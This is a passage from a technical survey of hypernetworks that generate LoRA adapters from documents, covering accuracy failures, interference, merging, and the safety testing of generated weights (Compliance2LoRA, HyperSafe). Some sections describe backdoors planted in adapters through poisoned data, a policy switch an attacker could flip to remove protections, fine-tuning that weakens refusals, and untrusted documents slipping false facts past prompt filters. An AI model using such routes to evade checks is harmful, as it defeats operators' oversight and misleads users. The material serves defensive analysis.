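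In the wrong answers for memory and adapter, the model usually stopped at the intermediate answer when memory held the first fact, as it did with "Havana". When the adapter held the first fact, the model also gave an intermediate answer, but with two chains it gave the correct chain's 48% of the time and the other chain's 46% of the time. The adapter had stored both facts without a usable link between each fact and its subject.

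Doc-to-LoRA has a similar weakness. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) examined SQuAD questions that Gemma-2-2B answers correctly with the passage in its prompt but incorrectly with the adapter. In 46% of these cases, the wrong answer was the correct answer to a different question about the same passage, compared with 10% for the base model without any document. An adapter can thus contain the right names and dates but attach them to the wrong questions.

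Zheng and colleagues told the model to answer with only the final name, so it could not write out intermediate steps. A model that could first write "The capital of Cuba is Havana" would only have to look up one fact in the adapter. This might help a good deal when the model already knows the first fact. It would help less when the first fact is in the adapter, since the model then starts from the wrong fact about half the time.

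### Why KID-Bench gives a much better result

On KID-Bench's 50 combination questions, Doc-to-LoRA scored 68%, compared with 74% when the document was in the prompt. This doesn't contradict the much lower scores of 3.1% and 0.25% on MHRBench, because the two benchmarks measure different things.

One of the sample documents in KID-Bench describes NordFjord as a Finnish company that builds tidal energy installations, and the question is "What currency does Finland use?", which a model can answer without the document. The scoring is also lenient, because a 64-token reply can mention several names and count as correct if one of them is right. MHRBench's questions depend on invented names, and it scores a single short answer. The systems and base models also differ, so some of the gap could be a real difference between Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE. MHRBench is the better guide until someone runs Gemma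 on KID-Bench's 50 questions with no document, which would show how many of them require combining the document with what the model already knows.

Keeping the text in the prompt seems to solve most of the problem. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested document adapters on questions that take several steps to answer. The adapters alone lost too much detail, but they improved the answers when the prompt also contained the documents. But including the documents gives up most of the savings in memory and computation.

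### Interference with unrelated questions

Charakorn and colleagues tested for interference by giving Doc-to-LoRA text unrelated to the question. They asked Gemma-2-2B questions from SQuAD and replaced each passage with either the line "You are a useful assistant." or a book chapter of about 4,000 tokens. The model could answer only from memory, so all the scores are low.

| Replacement text | Text in prompt | Doc-to-LoRA | Context distillation |
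|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction | 0.201 | 0.096 | 0.211 |
| Unrelated book chapter | 0.175 | 0.126 | 0.203 |

Doc-to-LoRA's adapter lowered the model's score by about half with the one-line text, a harmless instruction, and by more than a quarter with the chapter of irrelevant prose. Oddly, the instruction did more damage, possibly because it has only a handful of tokens, while the shortest text in the hypernetwork's training data had 32. The chapter is therefore the fairer test of an irrelevant document.

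Distilled adapters of the same rank did no damage, so the problem is the hypernetwork, not adapters in general. Charakorn and colleagues suspect the training data. Every question in it was about the accompanying text, so the hypernetwork could learn to generate adapters that always take the answer from the document. They suggest adding questions unrelated to the document. This should be easy with context distillation, because the base model can answer such a question with the document in its prompt, and its answer becomes the target as usual.

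Cheng and colleagues found much less damage. Without an adapter, Gemma correctly answered 14 of 15 well-known questions, such as which planet is the largest. With boosted adapters from unrelated conflict documents, it averaged 13.7. On 26 multiple-choice questions about school subjects, it got 23 right without an adapter and an average of 23.6 with an unboosted one.

The difference probably comes from the questions. An unrelated adapter also shifts the logits a little, and by the same inequality as before, the shift changes the answer only if it exceeds the model's margin. The margin is wide for a question about the largest planet, so a small shift doesn't change the answer. It is much narrower for a detail from a Wikipedia passage that the model last encountered in pretraining, and many SQuAD questions are about such details. Tests with famous facts will therefore tend to underestimate interference.

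### Boosting makes interference worse

If a stronger adapter overrides more facts, it should also disturb more unrelated answers. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 200 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, using adapters from three unrelated documents.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 31.5 | 65.5 |
| Generated adapter | 28.0 | 66.7 |
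| Selective boosting | 23.3 | 67.5 |
| Conflict-aware boosting | 20.2 | 68.0 |
| Conflict-aware boosting with relevance gate | 31.2 | 65.5 |

On Gemma, each increase in strength lowered the score, and conflict-aware boosting cut it by more than a third. Mistral's score rose slightly. It isn't clear why the two models differ, so an operator would have to measure the effect on each new base model.

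The relevance gate in the last row is a simple filter that compares the words in the question with those in the document, ignoring common words and words shorter than four letters. If none of the remaining words match, the program switches the adapter off and the base model answers alone. The gate restores Gemma's score because it almost always switches the adapter off on TruthfulQA. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the adapter any safer when the adapter is active.

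Matching words is also a crude way to judge relevance. The question "What did WHO ban?" has no long word in common with a document that says "The World Health Organization banned chocolate". In a test of 20 such paraphrases, the gate classified 17 as relevant, and all 20 after the team added a list of 30 abbreviations and allowed three-letter words. It is harder to prevent the gate from classifying unrelated questions as relevant. A question about the capital of Spain shares the word "capital" with the document about Lyon, so the gate would leave the adapter on for the kind of question the adapter is most likely to disturb.

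### Several documents at once

Doc-to-LoRA can stack adapters from the chunks of one document, which has the same effect as adding up their weight changes. If an operator loads the adapters for many separate documents together, most of the adapters are irrelevant to any given question, and their interference adds up too.

Derehag, who works at Midbrain, a company that builds memory systems for AI agents, tested this on SQuAD with Gemma-2-2B. F1 was 0.740 with only the relevant adapter and fell to 0.198 when seven unrelated adapters were added. Dividing the sum of the adapters by the square root of eight raised it to only 0.301. The model scored 0.870 with the text in its prompt. This is far worse than the result in the needle-in-a-haystack test, where Doc-to-LoRA handled 40 chunks but only ever had to answer one question.

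Part of the problem is the resemblance between generated adapters that Yang and colleagues found. The average cosine similarity between adapters for different passages, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.888 for SHINE and 0.144 for Doc-to-LoRA. If N adapters have equal size and every pair has similarity c, their sum is

√(N + N(N − 1)c)

times as large as one adapter. For ten adapters this gives 3.2 with no similarity, 4.8 with Doc-to-LoRA's and 9.5 with SHINE's. The part that all SHINE adapters share grows almost tenfold, while each document's own part stays the same size.

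The table shows F1 on SQuAD when one combined adapter answers questions about all the passages. Latent Merger, the team's own method, uses a small trained network to combine the hypernetwork's internal vectors for the passages before the hypernetwork turns them into weights.

| System and method | One passage | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, sum | 66.8 | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 |
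| Doc-to-LoRA, average | 66.8 | 24.1 | 19.3 | 18.6 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, Latent Merger | – | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| SHINE, sum | 56.8 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SHINE, average | 56.8 | 44.3 | 29.2 | 24.7 |
| SHINE, Latent Merger | – | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

SHINE's scores collapse first when its generated weights are summed, as the formula predicts. Averaging helps a lot because it keeps the part of the weights that the documents share at its normal size. But it also shrinks the part specific to each document, and with ten passages most scores are close to the base models' scores with no passage. Latent Merger is the best of these methods throughout, though it still loses most of the benefit with ten passages.

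Compressing the average of two Doc-to-LoRA adapters back to rank 8 raised F1 from 24.1 to 48.5, which is puzzling because compression can only discard information. The same compression made no difference for SHINE. Doc-to-LoRA's poor scores for sums and averages may therefore partly reflect something other than a conflict between documents.

Ordinary trained adapters seem to interfere with each other less. *Mostly Reading* (2026) merged 200 pairs and found that accuracy fell by an average of 0.026 when both documents came from the same domain and 0.005 when they came from different ones. However, accuracy can stay high even when stored facts are lost. According to Derehag, the same paper reports that merging sixteen or more adapters preserves 87% to 89% of their benefit on open-book questions, but only 12% to 16% on fill-in-the-blank tests, which isolate what the weights have stored.

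The model would do better if it could pick out the relevant adapter by itself. Derehag found that Gemma's internal state indicates which document a question belongs to, most clearly around layers 6 to 10, but by then the unrelated adapters have already affected the earlier layers. Small networks trained to use this signal didn't reliably separate the relevant facts from the rest. The signal's lateness alone doesn't explain their failure, because removing the unrelated adapters by hand from layer 8 onwards still gave an F1 of 0.611 with eight documents. With sixteen documents, the same intervention gave only 0.111.

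The simplest remedy is to join related texts before generating an adapter. In a test with Midbrain's records about users, Derehag turned each user's long-term notes into weights and left records of individual conversations in the prompt. Qwen3-4B then chose the correct reply from four options 39.1% of the time with one adapter for all the notes, 27.4% with a sum of separate adapters, and 39.0% with the notes as text. The conversation records alone gave 37.6%, so the notes added little either as text or as a single adapter, and their similar scores are weak evidence that the adapter can replace text. Summing separate adapters lowered accuracy almost to the 25% expected from guessing.

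## Can the behaviour of generated weights be tested and controlled?

Developers can test a hypernetwork on thousands of inputs and check individual adapters before use, but they cannot test every adapter the hypernetwork might generate. The two main attempts to use hypernetworks for safety each avoid part of this problem. Compliance2LoRA limits the conditioning input to combinations of eight written policies. HyperSafe generates a filter that decides whether the model should answer, and leaves the model unchanged.

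### A test covers only the inputs it samples

Developers of an ordinary language model test one set of weights, W. They can try only some of the possible prompts, but every user gets the weights they tested. A hypernetwork H gives a different model, with weights W + H(c), for each conditioning input c. If c is a contract, for example, tests of the model adapted to one contract don't cover the model adapted to the next.

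Han and colleagues list testing and controlling the behaviour of generated weights as an open problem. They note that current methods often produce weights "without explicit guarantees on their intended functionality", and that most research has put performance and efficiency ahead of security.

A developer can still estimate how often a hypernetwork generates a bad adapter, for example one that makes the model comply with harmful requests that the base model refuses. The developer can draw n documents at random, generate an adapter from each and test them all. If a fraction p of all documents gave bad adapters, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. If 1,000 documents give no bad adapters, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. At that rate, a service that generates 100,000 adapters could have up to 300 bad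 ones.

Generating an adapter is fast enough to make testing much larger samples practical. At CLIK's measured speeds, generating an adapter and using it to write 32-token answers to 100 test questions takes about 0.8 seconds. Testing 30,000 adapters would take roughly seven hours on one GPU and could bring the limit down to one in 10,000. Producing that many adapters by distillation would take more than five months, not including testing.

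A failure rate estimated from a sample of documents holds only for similar documents. A random sample of web pages, for instance, would not have revealed how much a one-line input to Doc-to-LoRA harms answers to unrelated questions. A low average failure rate also doesn't protect against someone who searches for a document that produces a bad adapter.

Test results would apply to more adapters if similar adapters behaved similarly. Cheng and colleagues took four pairs of documents and mixed the two adapters in each pair in different proportions. As the share of the second adapter grew, the model shifted gradually from the first document's answer to the second's. This is mildly reassuring, but it concerns only mixtures of finished adapters. Two documents can differ by a single "not" and require opposite answers, so testing the adapter for one may not show how the adapter for the other behaves.

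### Checking each adapter before use

An operator can also run a short test on every new adapter before anyone uses it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public collections host hundreds of thousands of ordinary LoRA adapters, and that people often deploy them after no more than "a quick sanity check". The paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A short test with ordinary questions can easily miss such behaviour.

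Choosing test questions is difficult even without an attacker. The boosted adapters of Cheng and colleagues did little harm on general tests, but they lowered accuracy from 60% to 44% on 20 questions with counterintuitive correct answers. When the team rephrased 69 questions about deep conflicts in several styles, success ranged from 71.0% for the original wording to 59.4% for a long-winded one. A test that uses only one phrasing per question can therefore give a misleading result.

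Another option is to examine the weights directly. According to *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026), the spectrum of an adapter's weights, roughly how strongly it acts in each direction, predicts whether the model will comply with harmful requests. This check could be very fast because the model wouldn't have to generate any answers. But a detector developed on fine-tuned adapters may not work on generated ones. Generated adapters concentrate more of their change in a few directions, so even a harmless one could look unusual.

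Whether these checks are worth running depends on how much an adapter will be used. For CLIK, asking 100 test questions would nearly double the time needed to prepare a document. That is a lot of extra time for a document that someone asks about twice, but it would be negligible if spread over a million requests to a task adapter.

### Limiting what an adapter can change

An operator can reduce the need for testing by restricting the adapters. The simplest restriction is a limit on size. If ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix M can lengthen a vector, the adapter changes a layer's output by at most

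(α/r) · ‖BA‖ · ‖x‖

An operator can calculate an adapter's strength before use and scale down any adapter that exceeds a fixed limit. This would catch adapters strong enough to ruin the model, as the skill adapters in *LatentSkill* did at twice their best strength. It wouldn't stop a small change from altering an answer when the model was nearly undecided. A low limit would also block legitimate corrections, because replacing a well-known fact takes a strong adapter.

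Restricting the adapter to certain layers similarly makes it less effective. Cheng and colleagues removed the boosted adapter from one third of Gemma's layers at a time. Success on deep conflicts fell from 71.0% to 52.2% without the first third, 40.6% without the middle third and 17.4% without the last. Every part of the network contributed to the override, so a developer can't confine the adapter to a small region without losing much of its effect. The best region also differs between base models, since the middle layers mattered most on Mistral.

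A developer can instead limit what the hypernetwork can output, as in Zhyper and MoEGen. These limits make the range of possible adapters easier to describe, but it is still far too large to test completely. A developer can test every adapter when the conditioning input has only a few hundred possible values.

### Switching safety policies on and off

A company may want its model to follow different safety policies for users of different ages or in different countries. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use a hypernetwork to avoid training a separate model for each combination of policies. They wrote eight policies, on subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation. Each can be on or off, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations.

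A frozen embedding model turns each policy into a vector. A small attention network combines the vectors of only the active policies. A plain multi-layer network then turns the result into a LoRA adapter. Every layer of the base model uses the same adapter matrices, as in *Code2LoRA*. The base models are the 1.5-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

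The base model produced the training data by answering each harmful request four times: with all the policies in its prompt, with all except the relevant one, with only the relevant one, and with none. The hypernetwork first learned to reproduce these responses without any policy in the prompt, and was then trained on preferences between them. The preferred response was the one written with the relevant policy if that policy was on, and the one written without it if it was off.

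The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that another model, Llama Guard, judged safe. All policies are active. "Dedicated training" means training the model itself to reason about the policies.

| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5 | 93.6 |
| Dedicated training | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1 | 97.6 |

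On the larger model, the generated adapter clearly works better than putting the policies in the prompt, reducing unsafe responses from 6.4% to 2.4%. It produces six fewer unsafe responses per thousand than dedicated training, a difference too small to matter much. It also reduces the average number of tokens per request from 2,082 with the policies in the prompt to 577, although a server could avoid much of the extra computation by caching the policy text.

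The safety rate counts only responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. But the policies have exceptions. The one on violence, for example, allows factual explanations of historical battles. The paper's other main measure, how often the model mentions a policy in its reasoning, doesn't show whether the model respects these exceptions either.

### How precise is the switch?

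The four kinds of training response cover only 18 of the 256 combinations. To test new ones, Pathmanathan and Huang switched off pairs of policies, which never happened in training. Another language model then counted the reasoning traces that discussed each policy. These are the counts for the larger model:

| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
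| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

The switch worked for all three pairs, but between 23% and 68% of the mentions of a policy remained after it was switched off. Switching off privacy and sexual content also raised mentions of misinformation by 35%, although that policy stayed on. In the smaller model, the same change lowered them by 20%. The alternatives also had side effects. For example, leaving out the same two policies in dedicated training lowered mentions of misinformation from 256 to 174 in the larger model.

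These tests cover three of the 238 combinations left out of training. An operator could test all 256, store the resulting adapters and remove the hypernetwork from the live system, so that everyone would use a tested adapter. This would no longer work if customers could write their own policies. The experiments include no policy that was absent from training, so they don't show whether the adapter would change correctly if someone added an exception to the text.

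The same switch turns a policy on and off, so whoever sets it controls the model's safety. Turning a policy off lowers the share of safe responses in some categories, as intended, but in others, such as violence, the model stays fairly safe because the base model already refuses such requests. A service that offers the switch to customers can keep certain policies permanently active on its own server. If an attacker can change the setting there, the training has made protections easier to remove, because the hypernetwork was trained to turn them off.

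### Generating a filter for each fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) generates a safety classifier for each fine-tuned model to compensate. The classifier is a small side network, 3% to 4% of the model's size, that reads the model's activations and gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system refuses. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

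The hypernetwork's conditioning input is a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model. To make it, the program runs 50 sample prompts from the model's task and averages the activations at each layer. The hypernetwork, which has about 230 million weights, turns these averages into the weights of the side network.

The team trained a side network for each fine-tuned model, starting every one from the same random weights so that their final weights would be comparable. The meta-training loss measures how far the hypernetwork's output is from those final weights and how well the generated classifier separates harmful prompts from safe ones, including prompts that didn't contribute to the fingerprint.

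The team fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 22 datasets, including science questions, maths and general instructions. They trained the hypernetwork on models from 18 datasets and tested it on models from the other four, then repeated this with two different sets of four. The table averages the 12 held-out datasets. The middle columns give the percentage of harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks that led to harmful output. Training used different prompts from one of these benchmarks, BeaverTails, and none from the other two. OneShot is an earlier method that further trains the fine-tuned model on a single safety example.

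| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, original | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 22.4 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuned, OneShot | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuned, HyperSafe | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 19.2 | 18.6 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| Fine-tuned, OneShot | 4.9 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 66.6 |
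| Fine-tuned, HyperSafe | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 72.8 |

HyperSafe reduces average harmful rates from between 19% and 31% to nearly zero, and the highest rate for any held-out model is 0.7%. The models lose little accuracy on average, though LLaMA's scores fall by about 3.5 points on both AG News, a news classification task, and Dolly, a set of general instructions.

The design also limits the errors that a bad side network can cause. The network can refuse a harmless prompt or let a harmful one through, but it can't make the model give a wrong answer to a prompt that it lets through. An operator can measure both kinds of error with labelled prompts.

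Each model may not need its own classifier. A side network generated for a LoRA model worked equally well on a fully fine-tuned model for the same task. With a fingerprint from only 10 prompts, the system still caught every harmful prompt in the test, but it refused more harmless ones, and accuracy on the yes/no questions of BoolQ fell from 86.9% to 82.3%. The fingerprint therefore seems to help mainly with recognising the task's ordinary prompts. Comparing the generated classifiers with a single classifier trained on all 18 datasets and reused for every model would show how much the hypernetwork adds. Llama Guard 4, a general classifier with 12 billion weights, missed 6.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 6.7% in HEx-PHI, but it wasn't trained on the same data.

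The results also depend on which fine-tuned models the hypernetwork was trained on. When Aliev and colleagues left out the instruction-following datasets, the harmful rate in one test rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. Leaving out the maths and programming datasets made almost no difference. Each base model needs its own hypernetwork. The benchmarks consist of existing harmful requests, not prompts written to get past this filter.

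### Do generated adapters weaken refusals?

No published study appears to have directly measured whether adapters from systems such as Text-to-LoRA or Doc-to-LoRA weaken a model's refusals. The HyperSafe experiments give indirect evidence, because ordinary LoRA adapters weakened refusals even after training on harmless data. The size of the effect varied widely between datasets. On AdvBench, LLaMA's rate of harmful responses rose from 0.2% to 40.4% after fine-tuning on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but only to 0.8% after fine-tuning on AG News.

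There are reasons to expect generated adapters to weaken refusals too. Text-to-LoRA was trained on hundreds of tasks in which the right response is always an answer, and Doc-to-LoRA was trained on questions that the document answers. Little in this training would teach either one to preserve refusals. However, Doc-to-LoRA's training targets are the base model's own answers, so its adapters may change the model's general behaviour less than training on outside data does.

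A team could easily run the experiment by generating adapters from a thousand harmless documents, asking each adapted model the 520 questions in AdvBench and comparing its refusals with the base model's. The worst adapters would matter as much as the average, because each one may serve a real user. The team could then try HyperSafe as a remedy, but generating a side network takes up to a minute, far longer than generating the adapter. This delay would be acceptable for a task adapter but impractical for most documents.

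### Documents from untrusted sources

A hypernetwork can turn a document into an adapter even if the document contains false statements or unwanted instructions. A prompt filter can check the document while it is in the prompt, but once it has become an adapter, the filter sees only the user's questions and cannot detect the problem. The adapter can also affect every user who shares it.

Filters can check the document while it is still ordinary text, before the hypernetwork converts it into weights. Filters that check the model's answers also still work. But a filter may miss a false statement that looks like any other, and an answer based on that statement can look normal.

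This risk grows as generated weights get better at overriding what the base model knows. Cheng and colleagues call their boosting methods a "misuse vector" because the methods help false documents replace true facts, as well as helping corrections replace outdated ones. They recommend boosting only documents from authenticated sources, checking the results against trusted material, and turning boosting off for questions the base model already answers correctly.

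All three measures have weaknesses. Authentication shows who supplied a document, but not whether it is true. A check against older material may reject an update that the operator wants to make. To turn boosting off for the right questions, someone has to know which of the model's answers are still correct. Authentication is the most practical of the three for a company that internalises only its own documents, but much less useful for a service that accepts documents from anyone.

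### Are adapted models overconfident?

An operator could accept a less accurate model if it gave a low probability to its wrong answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence:

error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

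If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 80 are right, its error is 0.10.

Trojan and Gębala tested HypeLoRA on CoLA and SST-2, with RoBERTa as the base model. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100. In SST-2, it judges whether a film review is positive, and its score is accuracy.

| Method | CoLA score | CoLA calibration error | SST-2 score | SST-2 calibration error |
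|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 63.9 | 0.120 | 95.0 | 0.046 |
| Transformer hypernetwork, generates A and B | 64.4 | 0.119 | 94.8 | 0.040 |
| Transformer hypernetwork, generates only B | 60.7 | 0.100 | 94.6 | 0.028 |
| Multi-layer hypernetwork, generates A and B | 63.5 | 0.116 | 94.8 | 0.037 |
| Multi-layer hypernetwork, generates only B | 48.3 | 0.130 | 92.9 | 0.047 |

Generating both LoRA matrices gives about the same calibration as ordinary LoRA. Fixing one of them, A, at random values improves calibration but lowers task scores with the transformer hypernetwork, and worsens both with the multi-layer hypernetwork. Trojan and Gębala suggest that fixing A keeps the model from becoming overconfident. They also found that longer training worsened calibration for every method, even while task scores were still improving.

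These results are weak evidence about systems that read text, because HypeLoRA's adapter doesn't depend on any input. It matters more whether a model becomes less confident when its adapter has failed to store a fact. If it did, an operator could send the questions the model is unsure about to another model that has the document in its prompt.

Training with the KL loss may discourage overconfidence, because a hypernetwork that can't determine which of two answers a document supports minimises its average loss by dividing the probability between them. But this applies only to documents like those in training, and weights generated from an unfamiliar document could still produce a confident wrong answer.

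### Logging, removing and regenerating adapters

Generated adapters are easier to undo than permanent changes to a model because the base weights stay frozen. An operator who finds a bad adapter can switch it off and get back exactly the original model. If the operator also logs which adapter produced each answer and which document produced each adapter, they can trace a wrong answer to its source document, correct the text and generate a new adapter in under a second. Ordinary LoRA adapters are just as easy to remove but take longer to replace.

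The log has to include the document, because nobody can easily recover its text from the adapter. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested this with 30,000 documents and their generated adapters. A network trained to reconstruct the text from the weights recovered at most 9% of the word pairs in 100 test documents, and a stronger language model did no better. The log also needs to record the versions of the base model and hypernetwork and any later scaling, or the operator may not be able to reproduce the adapter.

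The paper presents the failed reconstruction as evidence that adapters protect private documents, but an attacker who can use the adapted model can ask it about the document. An operator should protect an adapter as carefully as the document it was generated from, and delete both when someone asks for their data to be removed.

Removing one document's contribution is harder after adapters have been combined. If the operator has stacked several adapters, they can delete the rows and columns that came from that document. But an adapter generated from several joined documents has no separate part for each one, so the operator must regenerate it from the remaining texts. Removing an adapter also doesn't undo what the model has already done with it, such as sending a customer the wrong price.

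A log helps only after someone has noticed a problem, and the fault may lie in the hypernetwork. If the hypernetwork tends to generate adapters that weaken refusals, deleting one adapter leaves the same fault in the others. The developer then has to retrain the hypernetwork and regenerate every adapter. Regeneration is quick, but the new adapters have different weights from those that passed the earlier tests, so the operator has to test them all again.
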